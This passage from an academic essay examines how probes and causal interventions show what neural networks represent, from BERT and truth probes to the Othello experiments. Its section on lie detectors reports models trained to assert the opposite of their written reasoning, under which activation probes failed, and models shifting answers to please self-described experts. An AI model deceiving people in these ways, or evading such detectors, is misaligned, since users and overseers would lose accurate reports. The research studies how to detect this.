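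Pimentel and colleagues' measurements favour this second conclusion. For English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. Their probes reduced it to 0.23 bits using BERT and to 0.39 using fastText, which assigns each word the same numbers in every sentence. For Basque, 0.36 bits remained with BERT and only 0.29 with fastText, which would mean that BERT's activation held less information than the word alone. Their assumption rules that out, and they attribute the result to the difficulty of training probes with limited data. Their figures therefore show how much information particular probes extracted, which depends on the information's format.

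### Information that no single unit carries

The two units that match for plural subjects and differ for singular ones show how the amount of information can come apart from its format. Call them a and b, and let each be 0 or 1 at random, independently of the other. The property Y is their *exclusive-or*, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Y is 1 half of the time, so there is one bit of uncertainty about it, and knowing both units removes all of it. Knowing only a removes none, because Y then depends on b, which is still a coin toss. In symbols,

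I(a,b;Y) = 1 bit, while I(a;Y) = I(b;Y) = 0

A linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right, for example by outputting 1 when a + b − 0.5 is above zero.

| a | b | Y | a + b − 0.5 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0, correct |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1, correct |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1, correct |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1, wrong |

The four cases are equally common, so this probe is right 75% of the time. No other weights do better, since no weighted sum separates the matching pairs from the differing ones. Adding one hidden unit, c = max(0, a + b − 1), solves the problem. It is 1 only when a and b are both 1, so a + b − 2c equals Y in every row. The probe with the hidden unit has the same information as the linear one but does an additional step of computation.

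### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this difference into a quantity. Their definition starts with a set V of functions that an observer could apply to an activation, for instance all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about Y is the smallest average penalty that any function f in V can achieve:

H_V(Y|R) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[R](Y)]

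Here f[R](Y) is the probability that f gives to the correct answer, and "inf" means the lowest value that the functions reach or approach. The *usable information* is the reduction in uncertainty that R makes possible:

I_V(R→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R)

H_V(Y) is the smallest penalty achievable without R. If V includes every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

For linear probes, the pair (a, b) has 0 bits of usable information about its exclusive-or, c, even though one such probe is right 75% of the time. This is because −log p penalises confident mistakes. If a linear probe leans towards the right answer in three of the four rows, it loses more in the fourth than it gains in the other three, so the best it can do is answer "50%" every time. If a later layer computes c and passes it on along with a and b, the usable information rises to 1 bit, although the mutual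 information was 1 bit all along. Computation can therefore create usable information, as Xu and colleagues emphasise, which explains how a network's layers can make a property easier to read without adding any information about the input.

How much information is usable depends on the decoder, and choosing V, the set of allowed decoders, makes the assumption about the decoder explicit. If a researcher reports that layer 12 has 0.9 bits of linearly usable information about plurality, that figure applies to linear decoders and could be different for a decoder with a hidden layer.

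Usable information also helps with baselines. Researchers often subtract a baseline B's score from the activation's score. Suppose that an activation marks only what the word itself leaves open, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in this sentence. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on this activation would score below a probe on word identity, and subtraction would give a negative result for an activation that has picked up something interesting. Hewitt and colleagues' remedy, *conditional probing*, gives the baseline to both probes:

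conditional score = Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

Perf is a probe's performance, and [B; R] is the lists of numbers B and R joined end to end. The second probe receives zeros in place of R. If Perf is the negative of the average penalty, the score estimates H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R), which is how much R helps predict Y when B is already available.

They used conditional probing to re-examine ELMo's two layers. By subtraction, the first layer provided 0.20 bits of information about part of speech beyond the word's fixed numbers, and the second provided 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures rose to 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the second layer's apparent disadvantage therefore came from losing information about which word it was, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected.

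### Truth probes and the word "not"

The best-known disputes about probing concern truth. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes to judge from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and tested them on subjects left out of the training. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on Meta's LLaMA 30b with statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", then tested the probes on negated statements, about half of which were true.

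| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts, no negations added to training | Negated facts, after training on negated statements about companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

The probes in the third column scored below the 50% or so expected from guessing. Flipping every answer from layer 52 would have given 62.7% accuracy. The probes were still tracking something correlated with truth, but the correlation was reversed in negated sentences.

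The probes may have read only whether the core of a sentence is true, for instance whether Tripoli and Libya go together. Such a probe would be right about affirmative sentences and wrong about negated ones, because the truth of a simple sentence is an exclusive-or. The sentence is true if its core is true or it contains "not", but not both. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes had hidden layers and could have computed an exclusive-or, but training on affirmative sentences did not require it. The last column is stronger evidence against the probes, because their training included both the affirmative versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies. However, those 550 made up only about 3% of the training set.

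Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It uses pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, and trains a probe whose outputs p₊ and p₋ minimise

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second discourages the answer "50%" for both. Burns and colleagues reported accuracies that often exceeded 80%. But a probe can also reduce the penalty to zero by answering 1 for every sentence without "not" and 0 for every sentence with it. In one experiment on LLaMA's last layer, the probe's outputs averaged 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, and its accuracy was 55%. Burns and colleagues had adjusted the activations to hide which sentences were negated, but the adjustment did not work in this experiment.

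Later researchers made progress on negation. *Truth is Universal* (2024) proposed reading truth from two directions together, one that keeps its meaning in negated sentences and one whose meaning reverses. The resulting classifier was 94% accurate on simple statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) then traced the two directions through all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe always scores the false statement higher. In layers 4 to 10, linear probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on new sentences of the same kind but had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both.

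At layer 7, the direction that reverses accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the stable direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which *Truth is Universal* had analysed, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers the stable direction accounted for the larger share. One would expect this pattern if early layers register the core of the sentence and the word "not" separately, and later layers combine them.

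The early layers cannot be the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed at layers 52 to 60 of 60. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. Poulis and colleagues report there that their probes transferred well across simple logical changes, although they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success in their negation tests. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) confirms that negation is a weakness for probes on medical questions, while switching between formal and informal wording did little harm.

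Poulis and colleagues found a different limit in statements that require intermediate steps. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement also made the best truth direction almost perpendicular to the original. The largest model they tested had about 9 billion parameters (adjustable weights), so larger models may be more uniform.

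### How a probe finds the wrong property

A probe trained to detect truth may instead detect another property that matches the labels. If a property Z agrees with truth on every training statement, perfect probes for Z and for truth receive the same penalty, so training can produce a probe for whichever is easier to read from the activations. Levinstein and Herrmann list candidates such as "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". These are hard to rule out because researchers can confidently label only uncontroversial statements, and most of those are commonly believed and appear in textbooks. Probes for other properties can have the same problem. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes probes for language learners' proficiency that apparently relied on the essays' language and topic, and lost accuracy on new collections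 of essays.

Yetman replies that even a probe that finds only a correlate of the intended property shows that the activation carries information about that property, though indirectly. Cells early in the visual system likewise respond most directly to patterns of light on the retina, but the brain uses their activity as information about objects. This reply defends the information sense of "representation", but it does not establish whether the activation is about the intended property or its correlate, which is the disjunction problem again.

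Researchers can test whether a probe detects a correlate instead of the intended property by building cases where only one of the two is present. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) did this for eight linear probes from earlier work on truth, lying and deception. In one test, they ask the model for 7 + 6, with the answer in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is true but disobeys the instruction, while "[11]" is false but obeys it. In a second test, they show the model a series of wrong answers that a scoring rule rewards, which makes false answers more likely than true ones. In the third, the model plays a character who privately believes something false. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests.

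Von Klinski and colleagues also had three language models play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In much of the earlier training data, the instructions at the start of a conversation revealed whether the reply would be honest, so a probe could do well by detecting the instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues placed true and false replies after the same instructions, and many probes then failed. A new linear probe passed all three tests and separated true from false replies better than the others. Its training data included correct answers that conflicted with an instruction, so it was partly designed to pass the bracket test. Training on such conflicts is also the general remedy, but it works only for correlates that somebody has thought of.

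Probes have performed best in situations that resemble their training. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts induced the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. But both probes did much worse on 13 models trained to assert the opposite of what their written reasoning indicated. These results don't show whether any such probe detects a belief.

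Some researchers conclude that models have no general direction for truth. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for different tasks transfer poorly and mostly point in nearly perpendicular directions, though it counts any angle above 60 degrees (a cosine similarity below 0.5) as nearly perpendicular. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes limited to the labels "true" and "false" often assign one with high confidence to statements that are neither.

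In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B for each of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical). Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new statements of the same kind, and each also worked well on the other four kinds. But when the model changed a correct or incorrect answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert, the probes' AUROC was about 0.55, little better than chance. A single probe trained on all these kinds of data together did well on all of them. The researchers infer that the model has a general truth direction alongside more specialised ones, and that training a probe on only one kind of data often misses the general direction.

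The joint probe shows that truth is linearly usable across all these cases, but it could succeed without a single general feature. Suppose that direction w₁ separates true from false factual statements and stays constant for answers to users, while w₂ does the reverse. A probe can then use the sum w₁ + w₂ for both, even if no later layer of the model adds them. Ying and colleagues found at least five directions at right angles to one another that each performed well across domains.

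## Intervention experiments: what the network uses, and whether it can be wrong

A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the information the probe reads. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change an activation partway through the computation, let the remaining layers run, and compare the new output with the old one. This *intervention* tests whether the network "represents" the information in the sense of using it. Harding argues that interventions can also test for misrepresentation, which would bring engineers' experiments much closer to what philosophers ask for.

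### Three criteria and the edits that test them

Harding applies her criteria to a pattern of activations, meaning all the activations that one part of a network produces across the inputs of a task. The pattern represents a property Z, such as part of speech, if it meets three conditions:

1. *Information*: the pattern carries information about Z.
2. *Use*: the system uses that information to perform the task.
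3. *Misrepresentation*: the activation for a given input could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z.

A successful probe is enough to establish information. For use and misrepresentation, Harding specifies edits. Let h be the activation for one input, a(h) the edited activation, and g(h) the probabilities that a probe g gives to the possible values of Z. H again measures uncertainty, and

D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q)

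measures how far the probabilities q are from the probabilities p. It is zero when they match.

| Edit | What it must do to probes for Z | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate | H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)), so the probe is less certain | The output gets worse, so the system uses the information |
| Modify towards q | D(q‖g(a(h))) < D(q‖g(h)), so the probe moves towards q | The output changes as the proposed explanation predicts |
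| Correct | The same as modify, where q gives the true value of Z | The output gets better, so h misrepresents Z |

Every edit must also meet a *control condition*. For any other property Y, and any successful probe k for Y,

D(k(h)‖k(a(h))) ≈ 0,

which means that the edit leaves the rest of the activation's information more or less alone.

The probes stand in for the network's later layers. Researchers know all the arithmetic these layers perform but cannot directly observe how they decode part of speech. Harding therefore requires an edit to work on every successful probe that is a plausible substitute for the later layers. For example, if only a linear step remains after the edit, only linear probes qualify. She leaves open how to specify the full set of probes and accepts that experiments can only sample from it.

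### The noun that BERT took for a verb

Harding uses these edits to test whether BERT rejected "John danced waltzes across the room" because it represented "waltzes" as a verb.

Suppose the probes at some middle layer give "waltzes" a 90% chance of being a verb and a 10% chance of being a noun. The word is actually a noun, so the distance from the truth is log₂(1/0.1), or 3.3 bits. An edit that raises the probability of "noun" to 80% reduces the distance to 0.3 bits, which meets the condition for a correct edit. If the diagnosis is right, BERT should now give a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical.

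A rise would not be conclusive, because the edit might have directly encoded "grammatical" in the activation. One check is to make the same edit in "John danced waltzes across room the", which BERT should still reject. Another is to reverse the edit. If BERT accepts "John danced jigs across the room", pushing "jigs" towards "verb" should make it reject the sentence. Random edits of the same size should cause neither the rise nor the rejection.

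The control condition is hard to meet here because "waltzes" is singular as a verb ("she waltzes") but plural as a noun, so a successful edit will probably affect probes for grammatical number too. Harding accepts that when two properties cannot be separated, it may be indeterminate which of them the activation represents. Other words would help separate them here, such as "waltz", which is singular as a noun and plural as a verb ("they waltz").

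The diagnosis that BERT rejects the sentence because it represents "waltzes" as a verb is wrong if good probes classify the word as a noun at every layer. It is also wrong if researchers correct the activation at every layer where probes classify the word as a verb and BERT still rejects the sentence. If correcting only one layer has no effect, that is much weaker evidence against the diagnosis. BERT's output depends on the final-layer activation at the first token, so editing "waltzes" in that layer cannot change it. In earlier layers, attention may already have copied the mistake to other words. Yetman compares this redundancy to a house set on fire by burning grease and a lightning strike at the same time. Removing either cause alone would not save the house, though both were at work. To test for redundancy, researchers can rerun a network with each possible cause removed, and then with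 several removed together.

Under Harding's definition, a system uses information on a given input only if ablating that information makes the output worse. In this example, ablating part of speech would make the probes less sure that "waltzes" is a verb, which might well improve BERT's verdict. The definition would then imply, oddly, that BERT does not use its mistaken reading of "waltzes". It works better on sentences that BERT classifies correctly. Once ablation on those sentences has shown that BERT uses part of speech, editing the representation to the correct part of speech can test whether BERT misread "waltzes".

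### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tried something close to the ablate edit. They trained a linear probe to read a property from the activations that BERT uses to predict words, and then removed the direction that the probe relied on. If w is a direction of length 1, the edited activation is

h′ = h − (w·h)w

The probe's sum is now w·h′ = w·h − (w·h)(w·w) = 0 for every input, so the probe can no longer tell inputs apart. Another probe might still find the property along a different direction, so they kept training new probes and removing each one's direction until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

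Any large change to an activation can hurt a model's performance, so Elazar and colleagues compared each result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. In the experiment below, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy after removal | After random removal |
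|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (such as subject) | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (such as person) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that the network could use but did not. A linear probe found them with accuracy well above the roughly 59% expected from guessing, yet removing them did not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used them in earlier layers. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no relation to the damage caused by removing the property, though six properties are too few to detect anything but a strong relation.

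The figures for grammatical relations are much less informative, because removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations leaves very little information of any kind. Harding also objects that this method removes only what linear probes can read, and that it can disturb other properties whose directions overlap with those of the target property.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments with more precise methods. Mean projection takes the average activation for one label, such as "noun", subtracts the average for all other labels, and removes the resulting direction. It therefore needs only one direction per label. LEACE is more elaborate and provably removes everything a linear probe could use. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each removal, with accuracy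 after random removal in brackets.

| Property removed | Original method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

In the rerun with the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so there was no longer evidence that BERT used those two. This was at least partly because the rerun removed more directions than Elazar and colleagues had. The newer methods did provide evidence of use, since random removal by the same amount did almost no harm, but the effects were much smaller. Elazar and colleagues were therefore probably right that BERT uses these properties, but their figures for how much its accuracy depends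 on them were much too high.

### Beakers and board games

Removing a property can show that a network needs it, but not whether the network responds appropriately to a different value of the property. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested this in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* by giving two language models, BART and T5, an activation that no text had produced.

The models read a description of several beakers of coloured liquid, followed by an instruction, and then wrote the next instruction. One text ended with an instruction to drain beaker 1, and another with an instruction to drain beaker 2. Both began with the same description, but the activations for it differed because they also depended on the final instruction. Li and colleagues replaced the first text's activations for the description of beaker 2 with those from the second text. If these activations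 carried the beaker's current state, the model should behave as though beakers 1 and 2 were both empty and should not, for example, write an instruction to pour from either.

| Activations | BART: fits both beakers being empty | T5: fits both beakers being empty |
|---|---|---|
| Text that drains beaker 1 | 20.4% | 37.9% |
| Text that drains beaker 2 | 16.1% | 29.1% |
| Combination | 57.7% | 75.4% |

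Random damage would be unlikely to produce more instructions that fit two empty beakers, so the result is better evidence that the network uses the encoded information than removal alone could be.

Harding warns that borrowing an activation from another input assumes that the activation was accurate there. That assumption is fair here, because about 87% of the instructions each model wrote after the original text about beaker 2 were consistent with the beaker being empty. However, the experiment moved everything the activations carried about beaker 2, so it cannot show which part mattered. Li and colleagues also leave open whether the models' wrong instructions come from errors in the state or from later layers misusing an accurate state. The toy network's error with "the bus" raised the same question. A correct edit could help answer it, since the text determines exactly what each beaker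 contains.

The best-known experiment of this kind used a network trained on the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs on 64 squares and turn over discs that they trap. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a small GPT-style network to produce legal moves from lists of earlier moves. They didn't give it the rules or show it a board. Yetman reports that it chose a legal move up to 99.99% of the time, and 99.98% of the time when its training left out a quarter of the tree of possible games. It therefore can't have relied only on memorised games.

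Probes with a hidden layer could read the state of each square from the network's activations, but linear probes did poorly. The researchers then changed the activations to correspond to a different board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that the network's predicted moves changed accordingly.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) revealed a simpler code, which linear probes can read if their labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes had difficulty with "black" and "white" because those labels require an exclusive-or. A disc is black if it is "mine" when black is to move, or "yours" when white is to move. Adding a vector that turned "yours" into "mine" for one disc also changed the predicted moves to suit the new position. In *Linear Latent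 World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), linear probes worked even on a version of the network with a single layer.

The network relies on the board state more at some points in the game than at others. Near the end, almost every empty square is a legal move, and Yetman notes that the network often selects a move before it has computed the board. So the claim that it uses a representation of the board is true for some positions and doubtful for others, even though a probe might read the board equally well in both.

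### When the mapping does the work

The first Othello study needed a non-linear probe to find the board in the network's activations, but how complicated may the translation from activations to board be? Researchers face the same question whenever they claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. To test such a claim using *causal abstraction*, they pair each step of the algorithm with part of an activation. They then replace that part with its value from another input and make the corresponding replacement in the algorithm. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of cases in which the two outputs match.

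The part need not be a set of individual units. Researchers can first rewrite the activation h in new coordinates with a reversible function φ, replace some of the coordinates, and convert the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with the chosen coordinates taken from another input)

Most studies allow only linear functions φ, such as rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this limit, the method can match any network to any algorithm for the task the network solves, under assumptions they consider reasonable.

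An absurd algorithm for choosing between "is" and "are" shows how this can happen. The first step records whether the noun has an even number of letters. The second step, working directly from the phrase, records whether the statements "the number of letters is even" and "the noun is plural" are both true or both false. The last step uses these two records to work out whether the noun is plural, and picks the verb. For "the boys", the letter count is even and both statements are true, so the algorithm outputs "are". The algorithm always picks the right verb, but it implies that replacing the letter record with the one from "the men", where the noun has an odd number of letters, would change the verb to "is".

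An unrestricted φ can make it look as though a network works this way, even though no sensible network does. Suppose that every phrase has its own activation. Then φ can relabel the activation for "the boys" as the pair (even, "the boys") and the one for "the men" as (odd, "the men"). Replacing the letter record of "the boys" with that of "the men" gives (odd, "the boys"), a label that no real phrase has. The researcher constructing φ can pair this label with any unused activation, including one from which the rest of the network outputs "is". Doing this for every impossible label would give perfect interchange accuracy, even though the letters are counted only in φ, not in the network.

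This example relies on two of the theorem's assumptions. Different inputs must have different activations at every layer, so that φ can map them to different values, and every possible output must be reachable from some activation. The theorem also assumes that the inputs can be numbered one by one, that the algorithm's steps can be assigned to the network's layers in the right order, and that the network performs the task correctly.

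In experiments, the problem went further than the theorem. Sutter and colleagues used texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should be completed with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or second person named and then outputs the other name. With a complicated φ, the algorithm matched language models with random weights at up to 100% interchange accuracy, even though these models cannot do the task. It also matched a 410-million-parameter model almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. With linear mappings, the results followed the model's progress more closely.

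If a mapping fails on new cases, it may be supplying structure that the network lacks. When Sutter and colleagues tested φ on names that were not in its training data, its interchange accuracy was low. Similarly, in the letter-counting example, a list of impossible labels would give no guidance about a new noun. An untrained network is also a useful comparison, because if a method finds the algorithm there too, it has not shown that training put the algorithm into the network.

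Restricting φ to linear functions is reasonable if the network stores the relevant information linearly, but Sutter and colleagues say they have no formal argument for when it does. Even linear mappings were sometimes more accurate than the network itself. The formula that Zhang and McCoy tested in 2026 imposes a different restriction, allowing only products and sums of vectors for items and positions. These restrictions make an intervention stronger evidence by leaving less of the computation to the researcher's mapping. Harding's requirement that probes resemble what the later layers could do has the same purpose.

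Pimentel and colleagues found a similar problem with probes. If any decoder is allowed, every layer carries all the information in the input, just as nearly every network carries out every algorithm for its task if any mapping is allowed. A claim that a network uses a representation therefore also depends on an assumption about format, even though the claim rests on a causal experiment. The Othello result, for example, became more convincing once a linear code turned out to be enough.

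### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

Harding includes misrepresentation among her criteria because engineers often want to explain failures, and misrepresentation can explain them much as accurate representation helps explain successes. Yetman's account leaves it out. On that account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables behaviour that withstands small changes in circumstances, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman says these four conditions together are enough, but does not claim that all are necessary.

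Yetman's main argument uses maps of Toronto as an example. A traveller who consistently lines up an accurate map with the wrong compass direction will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about everything except the highways. Since people can fail with an accurate map and succeed with an inaccurate one, Yetman concludes that misrepresentation alone does not explain failure and need not be part of a test for representation.

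These examples do not show that a state can represent without being capable of error. The highway map is inaccurate because the streets are not as it shows them, so it is capable of error. The examples do undermine Harding's test, which counts an activation as a misrepresentation only if correcting it improves the output. The test would miss the errors in the side streets, because correcting them would not help the driver on the highway. It would also miss errors that cancel out. If a map has north and south reversed and a traveller always reads it upside down, correcting only the map would make the traveller get lost. In a network, however, training adjusts a state together with the layers that read it. If those layers always read the state in reverse, it may be better to say that it has the opposite content.

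Yetman adds that knowledge is a kind of representation that can't be false. But that is only because people don't call a false belief knowledge. The same brain state could have been a false belief if the facts had been different, so the state has a correctness condition.

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) demand more than Harding does. In *What does it mean to represent?*, they argue that a system misrepresents something only if it could in principle detect the error itself. They imagine a network that classifies a young face as old because someone has painted wrinkles on it. If the network is feed-forward, meaning that it passes activations in one direction from input to output, they say it has made no mistake "from its own perspective", because it responds to wrinkles and the wrinkles are there. But a person who takes a rope for a snake expects it to move or bite, and can discover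 the mistake when it does neither.

They illustrate this with a small simulated circuit. Its "salt" unit becomes active when it receives the signal for looking at something white. If the circuit then receives the signal for tasting but not the one for saltiness, an error unit becomes active and suppresses "salt". The circuit's organisation therefore makes some combinations of signals count against "salt", without an outside observer having to label the substance.

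That is a clear proposal for what makes an error the system's own, but detecting a conflict does not show which state is wrong. When "salt" is active and "salty" isn't, the substance may be sugar, or the taste signal may have failed. The proposal also leaves the content of the "salt" unit partly undetermined. A substitute that looks and tastes exactly like salt would never activate the error unit, so the "salt" unit might mean "salt" or "anything white and salty". Requiring that a system be able to detect its own errors also seems too strong for simple animals. A frog that snaps at a moving dot on a screen seems to have made an error about food even if nothing in its brain could ever reveal it.

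The argument about feed-forward networks also does not apply directly to a language model generating text. Each pass through the layers runs in one direction, but the token it produces is added to the input for the next pass. Later activations can therefore reflect a conflict between what the model wrote earlier and what it has read or written since. An experimenter could look for something like the error unit by writing a false board state into an early activation and checking whether later activations oppose or correct it. Such a correction would be evidence of error detection in this limited sense, but its absence would matter only to those who think representation requires error detection.

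### Whether training supplies the standard

According to teleosemantics, a network's training history sets the standard for what counts as an error, so an error can be the network's own even if the network doesn't detect it. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya reject this kind of account. They argue that the past is outside the system and cannot affect what it does now. They also argue that only an observer could grasp the connection between a present state and its history, and that this observer would need representations too, so the explanation would never end.

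Neither reason is decisive. Training affects the present network through the weights it produced, and it explains why later layers respond to a state as they do. A state can also be connected to its history without anybody knowing about the connection, just as a footprint can come from a particular boot that nobody will ever identify. Teleosemantics uses the history to settle which outputs count as failures. This is a different question from predicting the next output, which someone who already has the weights can do equally well without the history.

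For BERT and "waltzes", the training history answers the question fairly well. Engineers trained BERT on sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, so rejecting a grammatical sentence is an error by the standard that shaped its weights. No label marked "waltzes" as a noun, so the standard for the activation at that word must come indirectly, from what the activation contributes to correct verdicts. Suppose modify edits across many sentences show that BERT's verdicts are right when the activation matches the word's part of speech and wrong when it does not. That would explain why training favoured the match. The activation at "waltzes" then fails to do what such activations did when training favoured them.

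This standard is stronger than the one in Harding's definition, which judges outputs as good or bad by a task she stipulates. A researcher could instead choose the task of predicting which sentences a hurried reader would reject, and BERT's verdict on "waltzes" might then count as correct. The robust sense requires a reason to prefer one task over the other that doesn't depend on the researcher's choice, and the training labels provide that reason.

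The reason is weaker for many uses of language models. Harding points out that models are trained in several stages with different objectives, and that it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt counts as another. BERT first learned to predict hidden words and whether one sentence followed another. If the state for nouns arose then and later training only gave it a new use, the two stages could set different standards for the same activation.

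A network can be wrong by the standard of training even if training never removed the error. Because training lowers the average penalty, it may leave a mistake about rare words in place if fixing it would raise the penalty more elsewhere, but the mistake still adds to the penalty. It is less clear whether a network is wrong about a case unlike anything in training, such as the horses in fog, and the painted wrinkles might be such a case. If the engineers trained the network on people's real ages and included young faces with wrinkles, calling this face old was an error by the standard of that training. If old age and wrinkles always went together in the training pictures, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya's description is just as good.

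### What the edits leave open about content

The toy network shows why researchers need the training history as well as interventions. For "the bus", setting h₁ to 0 changes the verb from "are" to "is". If Z is plurality, this edit corrects h₁ and improves the output, so h₁ misrepresents the bus. But h₁ also fits a wider property, based on word endings and irregular plurals. If Z is that property, h₁ is already accurate. Researchers can run Harding's test with either property as Z, but the results don't show which one h₁ represents.

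Edits that modify a direction can still rule out many candidates for what it represents. If a direction in the Othello network represents a disc's colour, the effect of editing it should not depend on whose turn it is. If it represents whether the disc is "mine" or "yours", the same edit should make the network treat the disc as black on one turn and as white on the next. Testing the edit on both players' turns can therefore separate these hypotheses.

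Editing a network's activations can't show which of two contents a state represents if both predict the same outputs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents the Othello network as evidence that a model can keep an internal representation of the external state of the board. The experiments are good evidence that the network uses something with the structure of the board. But the list of moves fully determines the position, so every activation that matches the board also matches a fact about the list. If someone recorded one move of a real game wrongly, the network's state would match the record rather than the board on the table. The state would be wrong if it is about the board on the table, but right if it is about the position that follows from the recorded moves. Changing the activation would alter the predicted moves in the same way under either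 interpretation.

The training data favour the second view, because the network learned to continue lists of moves and its success never depended on a physical board. A robot that learned by looking at a board and placing discs on it could have the same code for "mine" and "yours" and respond to every edit in the same way, but its states would be about the discs. Interventions can show that either system uses the state, provided the researcher's mapping does not itself produce the result. To decide what the state is about, and so when it is wrong, a researcher also has to look at how the system learned and what its success depended on.

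## Claims carried from machine learning into other fields

The Othello experiments show that a network uses a state with the structure of the board, but not whether that state is about a board or a list of moves. Someone summarizing them in a sentence will probably write that the network "represents the board". This is true in the used sense and harmless among engineers, but a reader from another field may take it in the robust sense and draw a conclusion that the experiments don't support.

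The mistake has a simple form:

1. A state of the network represents X. (True in the information sense.)
2. Anything that represents X has the property P. (True in the robust sense.)
3. Therefore the state has the property P.

In the toy network, h₂ represents plurality in the information sense, because most nouns that end in -s are plural. A representation in the robust sense can misrepresent plurality, but this doesn't show that h₂ can, because no later step uses h₂ and training never adjusted it to match anything.

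Philosophers call this mistake equivocation. The conclusion may still be true, and the argument would work if the state also represented X in the robust sense, or if the information sense were already enough for P. Barez and colleagues give a general warning of this kind about the probing studies of 2016 to 2019, which catalogued a great deal of information in activations. They advise researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from its presence.

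People have used similar arguments to draw conclusions from activations about the structure of reality, belief and consciousness. The researchers who ran the experiments were often more careful than those who later described the results, so readers should check who made each claim.

### From similar activations to a shared reality

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues compared how different networks arrange the same inputs. Landau and Keren report that the study found the arrangements become more alike as networks get larger and do better on standard tests, even when the networks have different designs or when one processes pictures and the other text. Huh and colleagues proposed that the networks are all approximating one underlying reality, and named the idea after Plato's theory of Ideas.

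Comparing two networks unit by unit would be pointless. They may have different numbers of units, and the fifth unit in one has no special connection with the fifth unit in the other. *Kernel alignment* instead compares how each network relates pairs of inputs. Let f(x) be the activation that a network produces for input x, minus its average activation over all the inputs. The network's kernel is a table with one entry for each pair of inputs:

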